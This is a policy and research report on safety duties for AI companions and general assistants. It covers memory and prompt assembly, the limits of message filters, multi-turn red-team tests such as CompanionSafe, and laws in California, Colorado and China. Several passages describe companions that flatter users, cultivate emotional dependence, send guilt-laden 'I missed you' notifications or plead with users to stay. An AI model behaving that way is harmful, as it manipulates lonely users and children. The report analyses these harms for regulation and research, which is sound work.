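# Safety duties for AI companions and other systems that form relationships with users

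## How relationship-forming AI systems work and what message filtering can and cannot see

A relationship-forming AI system sustains an ongoing personal or emotional relationship with a user, however it is marketed. Some are companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where a user picks or designs a character and talks to it, often daily, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Others are general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people start using for tasks like drafting emails and later use to talk about personal matters like their marriage. The companion is the character that the user experiences as the other party in the relationship. The provider is the company that offers the system, and it may or may not have trained the underlying model.

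Providers commonly screen each message these systems write for content such as sexual material, threats and encouragement of self-harm. This screening is useful, but a relationship builds up over hundreds or thousands of messages, and a long run of them can harm a user even if a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single one. Legislators, researchers and companies disagree about what else providers must do to keep users safe.

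### Why general assistants count

People who turn to AI for company or emotional support mostly use general-purpose assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, taken before they began a month-long trial of AI relationships. A third (33%) had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% used AI designed for companionship. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it.

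For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who already used a chatbot at least weekly for emotional support, and had some of them keep diaries for four weeks. Recruitment was open to users of purpose-built apps, yet every participant used a general assistant. Most had started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters. "I actually don't remember how I got started," one of them said. The sample was small and limited to people who already had the habit, so it cannot show how common this drift is, but it does show that people can use a product for something other than its intended purpose.

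This matters for the law because a statute has to say which systems it covers. New York defines AI companions by their design. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the provider of a general assistant could fairly argue that the law doesn't cover it. California defines companion chatbots by their capability. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a companion chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship across interactions, and productivity tools are exempt only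 if they do nothing else. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, of 17 September 2026, goes further. It puts AI companions and general conversational chatbots in separate categories but applies the same duties to both, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

### How a lasting character is put together

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, and ordinary chatting does not change the model from one message to the next. The character seems consistent because software rebuilds it from five parts every time the user sends a message.

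The system's fluency and much of its manner come from the trained model. Kirk and colleagues use the term "relationship-seeking behaviour" for displays of personality and humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signals of investment in the user. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour and found that scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. They also showed that a developer can increase or decrease it. By adding a multiple of one vector to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, they changed its manner from cold and formal to warm and confiding without any written instructions.

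The character instruction comes next. This block of text gives the companion's name, history, relationship to the user and way of speaking, and the user never has to look at it again. Providers usually add their own instructions.

The software then adds stored memories and the recent conversation. Xoul.AI, a companion provider, describes the process in *Memory & Context*. When the user sends a message, the software combines the response style, the character, the user's persona, the scenario and the memories into one document, the prompt, and fills the remaining space with the latest replies. A free user gets about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, about four characters on average). The company estimates that heavy use of the other fields leaves space for about eight long replies of 500 tokens each, or roughly 4,000 tokens, a third of the total. Older replies drop out, and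 the model responds without them.

Persistent memory, which stores information from earlier sessions for use in later ones, makes up for part of that loss. Xoul.AI has a memory field of up to 5,000 characters. On other platforms, software selects which memories to use. Aurinfer's *Memory Engine*, a tool for people who build characters, puts ten memories into each prompt by default and lets the builder set how memories decay and which ones rank first. General assistants have similar features. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes the people and places in a user's work and life.

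The last part of the system is the interface. Notifications let the companion start a conversation, a voice makes it feel more like company, and streaks or other rewards give the user a reason to return the next day.

A provider that hosts the system has technical control over all five parts, and the user has a clear view of very little.

| Part | What the user can normally see | What the provider can change without telling the user |
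|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A model name, at most | Replace or retrain the model, or adjust its warmth |
| Character instruction | The text the user wrote or chose | The provider's own added instructions |
| Recent conversation | The full chat log | How much of the log reaches the model |
| Stored memories | A list or a summary, often incomplete | What the software saves, ranks, recalls and discards |
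| Interface | Nearly everything on the screen | The rules that decide when a notification goes out and what earns a reward |

The row on memories describes current practice. OpenAI states that the memory summary it shows users may leave things out, that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it, and that what ChatGPT derives from past chats changes as the system updates it. Changes to the model can be just as hard to spot in advance. Vecchione and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update after users noticed excessive validation in the way it talked to them and complained.

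### How a message filter works

Content moderation means rules and filters that check single messages or short exchanges and then block, replace or flag them. The usual filter is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples. It scores each message for each category of harm, for example between 0 and 1. The provider sets a threshold for each category, and the system acts when a score reaches it. It may block the reply, replace it with a refusal, alert a human reviewer or show a crisis line number. Some newer filters instead label a message safe or unsafe and give a category, and the system acts on the label in the same way.

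Lowering a filter's threshold stops more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. Companion users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) complained of both kinds of filtering error: unsolicited sexual and violent content that a filter should have stopped, and filters that were triggered during harmless conversations and left them feeling stigmatised.

Filters suit harms that can be recognized from a single message. A sexual message to a thirteen-year-old is wrong regardless of what came before it, and so is a message urging someone to cut herself. California's law relies on this kind of recognition. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services when a user expresses such thoughts. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also take reasonable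 measures against sexually explicit images and replies telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Providers also train the model to respond better, which leaves less for the filter to stop. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standard.

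### A lonely child, over six weeks

Roeingh illustrates the limits of this approach with a companion that remembers a child was lonely, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. The hypothetical example below spreads this case over six weeks and adds some details.

On a Monday, a ten-year-old girl writes to her AI companion that nobody sat with her at lunch. The software stores this and adds it to the prompt on Tuesday, and the companion asks whether lunch was any better. When she later stays away for two days, the app sends a notification saying that the companion missed her. In the third week, she tells the companion that she has fallen out with a friend. It replies that it will always be there and that she can come back and talk whenever she feels misunderstood. By the sixth week, she opens the app before school, after school and in bed, and she no longer tells her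 mother about her day.

A message filter scores each message separately for sexual content, self-harm, violence and hate, and it flags a history only if at least one message crosses a threshold on its own. If an AI companion tells a user "I missed you" forty times, the scores stay near zero and every message passes. Each message should pass when judged alone, since an affectionate relative might have written it. Lowering the threshold does not help, because a setting strict enough to block the fortieth message would also block the first.

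Suppose the first three weeks of messages are identical, but in the fourth week the girl joins a choir, makes up with her friend and opens the app only on the occasional evening. Few people would call that harm. She may have an attachment, an emotional bond with the companion, and it may have done her good. In the other version, she looks more like a case of emotional dependence, meaning reliance that persists though it brings little benefit or displaces other parts of life. Laws and studies draw the line between attachment and dependence in different places. The companion's early messages are the same in both versions, so they can't be used to distinguish them. The versions differ in how often she comes back, what she has stopped doing, and how the companion responds when she mentions other people.

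Relational safety means judging a system by how the whole course of interaction affects the user. Vecchione and colleagues argue that existing safety frameworks look for acute harm and largely miss what develops over weeks of use. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, similarly includes a focus on design features rather than content among its principles for legislation.

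The girl's case is hypothetical, but warning signs are also thinly spread in real conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, by which they mean reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or harmful to the user's autonomy. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of the users' turns contained any. These behaviours appear in what users write, so a filter that checks only the companion's replies would miss them.

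The same study also gives a reason not to react to every sign of overreliance. Observable harm, such as a damaged relationship or a loss of confidence in one's own judgement, appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12, while 72 had at least one sign of overreliance. A system that flagged all 72 would therefore have been right about harm in at most one case out of six. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on signs that recur and compound. Their transcripts came from volunteers, and the median user contributed only 47 turns, so the study is better evidence of what dependence looks like in text than of how it grows over a year.

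### Classifiers that take in the whole conversation

Llama Guard, Meta's widely used open moderation filter, already classifies a message within a conversation of several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) counts it among several deployed systems that take context into account.

Checking each exchange separately may miss little for some risks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored mental health conversations both as wholes and one exchange at a time, and the average of the separate scores closely tracked the score for the whole. If that result holds up, much of the danger in such conversations is visible in individual exchanges. But the method cannot account for a reply whose meaning depends on what came earlier, which is the problem in the lonely child's case.

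*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of companions. It had one model play a user instructed to press for a particular harmful behaviour, and tested ten models as the companion. On average, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues turned unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues, so a one-turn test misses most failures. Seven turns also give a companion seven chances to fail, so the rise does not show that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. If every turn had carried an independent 9.8% risk, about half of the seven-turn dialogues would have turned unsafe.

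Liao and colleagues then tested existing filters on dialogues of this kind, including four harms specific to relationships: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are right) and recall *R* (the share of real cases found) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Two filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored zero on all four. Qwen3Guard's zeros are weak evidence that it misses these harms. It uses a fixed list of categories and scored zero on eleven of the thirteen in the test, including hate speech, so its labels probably didn't match the test's. Llama Guard's zeros are stronger evidence, because the researchers had given it their categories and it scored about 41 on hate speech and on substance abuse. It scored only 15 on self-harm, however, so an off-the-shelf filter can miss even the harms it was built to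 catch when they appear in companion dialogue.

Training a filter on labelled dialogues closes part of the gap. Liao and colleagues took each failed dialogue up to and including the first offending reply and labelled it unsafe, then labelled the same text without its last exchange safe. Training a version of Llama Guard on these pairs raised its average score across all categories from 20 to 68. It scored 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, but only 24 on disregard.

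Other designs follow the conversation as it unfolds. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) adds a separate monitor that can leave the assistant alone or have it probe the user's intent, steer the topic or refuse. The milder options matter because heavy-handed intervention makes a system refuse harmless requests. The safety system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on which turn the risk began. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards for risk that emerges over time. According to OpenAI's help pages, some use of context for safety continues in rare, high-risk situations even when a user has switched memory off. Nguyen and colleagues found that open models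 could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 overreliance behaviours in at least one set-up.

So the technical gap is narrowing, and some of what now seems undetectable will probably turn out to be detectable, but the remaining gap is large. Liao and colleagues stopped at seven turns, and the mental health system's test of longer conversations stopped at 18, while the girl's six weeks would include dozens of separate sessions. Even if a classifier detected her growing reliance, the provider would still have to decide what to do about it.

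### What remains for the provider to decide

A message filter cannot settle four questions about a companion system. The first is what the system should remember about a user, and for how long. The second is whether the companion's character and safeguards are the same in the sixth month as on the first day. The third is whether a provider may design the system to encourage dependence, must avoid it or must watch for it. The fourth is what should happen when a company retires a model or closes an app. A filter has no message to score in that case, though users may lose a companion they have talked to for years.

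Views on what providers owe users fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that disclosure, crisis protocols and user choice are enough, with parents choosing for children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), for example, favors parental controls over blanket restrictions. The second holds that providers must not design systems in ways likely to create emotional dependence, a rule the KIDS Act proposal would write into law for systems open to minors. The third holds that providers owe continuing care to users who have become attached, including when they change the companion or shut it down.

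## The view that disclosure, crisis protocols and user choice are enough

Most US state laws on AI companions start from this view, the lightest of the three, which lets adults choose their own companions once the provider has met basic duties of disclosure and crisis care. Several states have gone further for children.

### The case for leaving the choice to users

The law lets adults keep friendships that do them no good, or spend every evening on video games, without having to prove that these are healthy. Defenders of AI companions, many of them users, want the same freedom. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, describes commenters who wrote of relationships they could not safely leave, a lifetime of exclusion as neurodivergent people, or isolation after migrating. The researchers could not check these accounts. If they are true, the realistic alternative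 to a companion may be no company at all, and a rule that makes companions colder would not give these users friends.

Some evidence suggests that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and the chatbot eased loneliness about as much as the person did. The test was short, but clinicians have little else to offer. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* points out that they can diagnose loneliness and counsel patients about it but "cannot prescribe social connection". Asked about China's new restrictions on companions, a therapist told TechRadar that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful".

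Users' experiences differ widely. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) formed no real connection with the characters but found that "talking to them does ease my loneliness". Another called using them an unhealthy way of coping and reported getting so attached that the conversations lasted hours. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes similar variation across studies. In a large Japanese sample, the link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest people, while other research links intensive use to lower well-being. Defenders of this view see the variation as a reason to let people decide for themselves, since a rule written to protect the second user would also restrict the first.

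The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonpartisan think tank, makes the fullest policy argument for this view in an August 2026 report. The report is about children, but much of its reasoning also applies to adults, whose freedom to choose is harder to dispute. ITIF accepts that chatbots have done serious harm, including in cases where children killed themselves, and argues that each documented harm calls for a targeted remedy. It supports crisis referrals for suicidal conversations. It wants chatbots that pose as therapists to meet standards like those for human professionals; Pennsylvania accused Character.AI of allowing such chatbots in a May 2026 lawsuit. ITIF would address most other harms through parental controls, digital literacy and industry standards.

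ITIF opposes broadly worded rules. A "duty of care" to prevent harm does not specify which replies are illegal, so ITIF expects expensive lawsuits and expects providers to protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about eating disorders, sexuality or mental health. It also objects to bans on "sycophancy", since users may disagree about whether a reply is flattering or polite. It adds that a government probably violates the First Amendment if it decides which conversations are harmful to minors. Any rule that treats minors differently also pushes providers to check everyone's age, which takes away some of adults' privacy.

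American Action Forum's *AI Companions* raises the concern that differing state rules will fragment the market and make compliance more expensive. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026.

ITIF also rejects talk of addiction, and one trial gives that position some support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people assigned to use a companion differ from people who seek one out. The result is a good reason not to call companions inherently addictive, but it is weaker evidence that no users become addicted.

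Two of ITIF's arguments are less persuasive. It cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that people enjoy affirming language "paired with safe systems". But if people prefer a system that advises them badly, their preference is poor evidence that it serves them well. ITIF also concedes that a companion that turns "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in is a negative use of the technology. No crisis protocol would catch this behavior, and ITIF's solution, having parents switch such features off, does nothing for lonely adults.

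### What twelve states require

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on AI companions, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. New York added another law in October 2026.

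All twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to help. Usually, providers can't offer the service without such a protocol. All but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content, limiting manipulative engagement and giving parents control over settings. Several also bar a chatbot from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional.

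The laws share these duties but differ in which systems and users they cover. Most apply to systems with human-like features that sustain a relationship, but those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any bot that simulates human conversation, subject to exemptions. Washington forbids a chatbot from claiming outright to be human, whoever the user is, while several other states apply that rule only to conversations with minors.

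### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) puts this view into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from under-18s. His reason, quoted by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), was that the state cannot prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

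The notice clause in SB 243 addresses deception but not attachment. It requires a notice that the companion is artificial only "if a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it human. A provider may therefore owe no notice to an adult who has talked to a Replika character for two years and knows it is artificial.

The law's crisis protocol, which refers users to a hotline or text line, covers users of every age, and the operator must publish its details. The law requires nothing more if the same user comes back the next night and says the same thing, so an operator could show that user the same hotline number thirty nights in a row and still meet this part of the law.

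Further duties apply once an operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that the companion is an AI and, at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, show a reminder that the companion is not human and that the minor should take a break. The law requires this reminder "by default", which seems to allow a setting that turns it off. It also does not define a continuing interaction. The ten-year-old in the earlier example opens her app before school, after school and in bed, and if each visit counts separately, she might never see a reminder. The only other duty specific to known minors is the one on sexual content. Operators must give all users access to a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

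From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols, without any personal information. The office publishes data from the reports. The count alone will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the detector works well, or that it wrongly flags figures of speech such as "that joke killed me".

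The strongest part of SB 243 is probably the right to sue. Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can ask a court for an order to stop it, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But nothing in the act forbids a companion from cultivating dependence, so a claim on that ground would have to rest on other law, which the act expressly leaves in place.

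A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill that would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, undergo regular third-party audits and publish summaries of the findings. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed that version. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters because it had been narrowed. A California Senate press release promoted the bill as "common-sense guardrails".

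Even this modest law leaves providers unsure whether it applies to them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that compliance may depend on whether repeated customer interactions count as "sustained", and that the uncertainty is greatest for general-purpose systems. ITIF's worry about vague terms therefore applies to light rules too.

### Where state law already goes further

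Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Tobey and colleagues explain that in Oregon, the provider must draw on clinical best practice to decide what further help to give a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis resources. To comply, a system has to keep track of what happened earlier, so a filter that scores each message separately will not be enough. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

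Colorado has gone into the most detail. Its Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* lists safeguards against "statements that simulate emotional dependence" among the Act's protections for minors. On 11 August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules for how it would judge compliance. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a deadline of 23 September for a revised draft and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, so the final wording may differ from the August text compared below.

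| Subject | California, SB 243 | Colorado, act and August 2026 draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice for adults | Only where a reasonable person would be misled | At the first interaction each day, when the user asks, and every three hours or as a constant label |
| AI notice for minors | Disclosure, plus a break reminder every three hours | A label visible throughout the conversation |
| Finding out who is a minor | Duties apply if the operator knows | The operator must estimate users' ages |
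| Rewards | No rule | No unpredictable rewards meant to increase minors' engagement |
| Simulated emotional dependence | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent it with minors |
| Memory of past sessions | No rule | Off by default for minors |
| Annual report | Number of crisis referrals; protocols | Also total conversations, share of referrals that were correct, and testing methods |

The draft turns "simulated emotional dependence" into behaviours that an operator can test for. Regulators would ask whether the operator had used realistic scenarios involving minors to check that the companion does not claim to be human, claim a romance between a minor and an adult, urge the child to withdraw from parents, ask her to keep conversations secret, present itself as her primary relationship, or use loneliness or guilt to keep her talking. They would also ask whether the safeguards still worked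 after a model update. The test for loneliness and guilt should catch messages such as a notification telling a ten-year-old that her companion missed her, which passes any ordinary message filter.

This list addresses much of the complaint about vagueness, because a tester can check, for example, whether a companion asks a child to keep a secret. Other parts of the draft are vaguer. The department would weigh all the circumstances to decide whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship", which affects some exemptions. Those circumstances include personalised dialogue, recall of past conversations and a failure to address "continual validation". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all personalise dialogue and recall past conversations, and no provider can tell from that wording how much validation is too much. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws*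 (2026), a client update from the law firm Seyfarth, warns that the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest.

Age estimation is the protection for children that burdens adults most. Under the draft, an operator could not rely only on users' own statements of age, accept government ID as the only proof, or treat an inconclusive result as proof of adulthood. Some adults would presumably have to prove their age or accept a child's version of the service. The draft limits what an operator may collect and keep for this purpose, which reduces the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

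The draft's reporting rules improve on California's. An operator with 1,000 referrals in a million conversations would have to give both numbers and say what share of the referrals involved real risk. If 900 did, its precision would be 90%. Precision doesn't account for missed cases, however. If 3,000 conversations had contained real risk, the operator would have caught only 30% of them. To address this, the draft asks operators to describe how they find and measure missed cases, and how they respond to suicide risk that builds up through repeated interactions. The first report's dates need correcting, since it is due by 1 July 2027 but is supposed to cover all of calendar year 2027.

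The proposed rules on false professional claims cover whether an operator has controls against characters with names like "therapist" that would mislead a reasonable user. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the official statement of purpose, says the drafters tried to distinguish false representation from role-play and fiction, so an adult could presumably still write a story with a psychiatrist in it.

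For adults, Colorado law still mostly matches the view that disclosure, crisis protocols and user choice are enough, because nearly all of its further protections apply only to minors. An adult who talks to a companion for six hours a day would get more frequent notices than she would in California, and an escalation procedure if she became suicidal, but little else.

### Do reminders help?

The laws rely heavily on telling people that a companion is an AI. ITIF agrees with much else in the laws but thinks this part is close to useless. It predicts that most users will ignore the warnings, just as they click through cookie banners. It also opposes mandatory break reminders because it thinks chatbot companies, like streaming services, should be free to decide whether to show them.

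Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders can hurt users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that legislators assume users will grow less attached if they remember the companion is a machine, and that studies of people in such relationships do not support this. Users already know, and become attached anyway. Knowing may even strengthen the bond, because people confide in a chatbot when they trust it not to judge them or gossip, and confiding builds closeness. Reminding an isolated person that her only confidant isn't human may deepen her isolation. The researchers fear that in extreme cases it could feed suicidal thoughts, and they cite a young person whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. That message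 is evidence that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder prompted it.

Experiments on labels give a more mixed picture. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, who took part in a text exchange designed to build closeness fast. Either humans or a language model had written the partner's replies in advance. In the more emotional exchanges, the model's replies produced more closeness than the human ones, but only when they were labelled as human-written. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* explains that the model revealed more about itself and participants responded in kind. *Against frictionless AI* reports a similar pattern for empathy, with people rating AI-written sympathy above human-written sympathy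 until they learn its source.

So an AI label can reduce closeness, at least between strangers. Another experiment is evidence against the claim that people open up more to a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes 22 adults who each talked to two chatbots that used the same language, and who disclosed more to the one that researchers had introduced as human. The sample is very small, and the result may be compatible with the claim, because the volunteers were given their chatbots, whereas people who confide in a companion have often chosen it because it isn't a person.

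These experiments vary what people believe at a first meeting, so none of them tests what the statutes prescribe. SB 243 requires reminders for children who may have known the companion for months. To settle the matter, a trial would need to randomly assign attached users to regular reminders, well-timed reminders or none, and follow their attachment, distress and contact with other people over several months. Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority". Until someone runs that trial, I would not count on reminders to prevent dependence. The warning that they do harm rests more on plausible argument than on measurement.

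The most common objection to disclosure notices is that they tell people what they already know. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* found that its participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and still took comfort in it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* traces the pattern back to 1966 and the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute feelings to a program even when they know it is one.

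Defenders of notices can reasonably reply that users sometimes lose sight of what they know. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* described a past attachment that reached a "borderline delusional level", with the characters seeming more real and sentient than intended. A plain statement of fact might help someone in that state, or a young child. Defenders can also say that a notice was never meant to reduce attachment. If attachment is a legitimate choice, the notice only has to ensure that nobody makes that choice under a false belief. This reply is sound, but it gives up the claim that notices protect people from dependence.

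Timing and wording probably matter more than frequency. A three-hour timer goes off whether the user is discussing homework or a bereavement, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want reminders to pause at some moments. Colorado's constant label for minors cannot be paused, though users may stop noticing it, which would limit both its harm and its benefit. The draft rules are more flexible for services without a screen, where regulators would consider whether the operator had tested users' understanding and delivered the notice at meaningful points.

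Break prompts have a somewhat better rationale, because some users want to cut down and can't. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found teenagers asking one another how to stop. It proposes that, instead of rigid time limits, chatbots use casual, nonjudgmental encouragement within the conversation to help users reconnect with offline life. Research on social media supports this, finding that gentle nudges helped teenagers use those services more deliberately. The idea is promising for companions but has not yet been tested on them.

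User choice has another problem that better-timed reminders would not fix. An expert in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* sees value in some AI companionship and opposes a wholesale ban, but objects that consent shifts responsibility onto users without making the product much safer. Part of the problem is that users don't know everything they are consenting to. They know that their companion is software, but usually not whether the provider has tuned its warmth to bring them back, what rule triggers the message saying it missed them, or whether the same model will answer tomorrow. None of the duties common to the twelve state laws would require providers to disclose these things.

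## The view that systems must not cultivate emotional dependence

Some critics of AI companions want the law to limit how providers tune a companion's warmth and time its messages, not just require providers to tell users about these practices. China has adopted rules of this kind for both adults and children. New York and Connecticut have passed laws that protect minors, and the European Commission has proposed one.

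### The argument from design

Roeingh argues that the harm builds up over time as constant availability, simulated affection, personalisation and reinforcement combine, even if each is harmless alone. The provider makes most of these choices before the user types anything, so a rule against the harm has to govern design.

Users cannot easily protect themselves from emotional dependence because it develops gradually. The ten-year-old in the earlier example reads one kind message at a time, and no single message shows her that in six weeks she will have stopped telling her mother about her day. By the time the change is large enough to notice, she is already attached to the companion she has to judge. Defenders of user choice treat a wish to keep talking as a sign that the companion is good for the user, while critics answer that the product helped create that wish.

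The provider also has a reason to encourage dependence, because subscriptions and advertising both earn more when users return. Børns Vilkår, a Danish children's organisation and member of the children's rights network Eurochild, calls this the "attachment economy". European Policy Centre fellow Goutbeek (2026) examines the business logic of emotional connection and argues that existing EU regulation is insufficient.

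Attachment is not wrong in itself. A child may confide in the same companion for months without obvious harm. Roeingh thinks the grey area begins once the bot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

The claim that users cannot see the harm coming is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, because some do. Teenagers on Reddit ask one another how to stop, though they ask after the habit has formed, which is roughly what the argument predicts. The argument also assumes that warm design causes dependence, which experiments would need to test.

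### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

Under Article 2, the Measures cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are excluded unless they involve such interaction. A general assistant could therefore be covered if people confide in it, though the text does not specify how much confiding that takes. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins says the Measures are unlikely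 to apply to providers based abroad.

Two articles deal with dependence directly. Article 8 forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. The wording joins these into one chain of events, so a regulator may have to show that relationships were damaged as well as that users became dependent. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. An internal target for hours spent with a companion might count as evidence of such a goal, while a single fond message probably would not.

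The remaining duties are more mechanical. When a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must use a pop-up or something equally prominent to remind the user that the replies come from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind any user, dependent or not, to watch the time. The full text states this duty in a separate sentence, although Latham & Watkins present it as a measure for dependent users. Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to quit. When a user asks to quit by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. A companion that responds by pleading with the user to stay would break this rule. Providers must also give notice when they close a service.

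Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent if the user is under 14. Providers must also build a mode for minors, with time limits and tools that let parents block particular characters and cap spending.

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China released for comment on 27 December 2025 (*国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025) went further than the final text in several respects. The table compares the two, drawing mainly on Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026).

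| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction, sustained or not | Sustained emotional interaction, with named exclusions |
| Detecting dependence | Provider assesses users' emotions and level of dependence | Provider acts when it finds signs of dependence |
| User who clearly raises self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | Provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
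| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent under 14 for the rest |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Chats as training data | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

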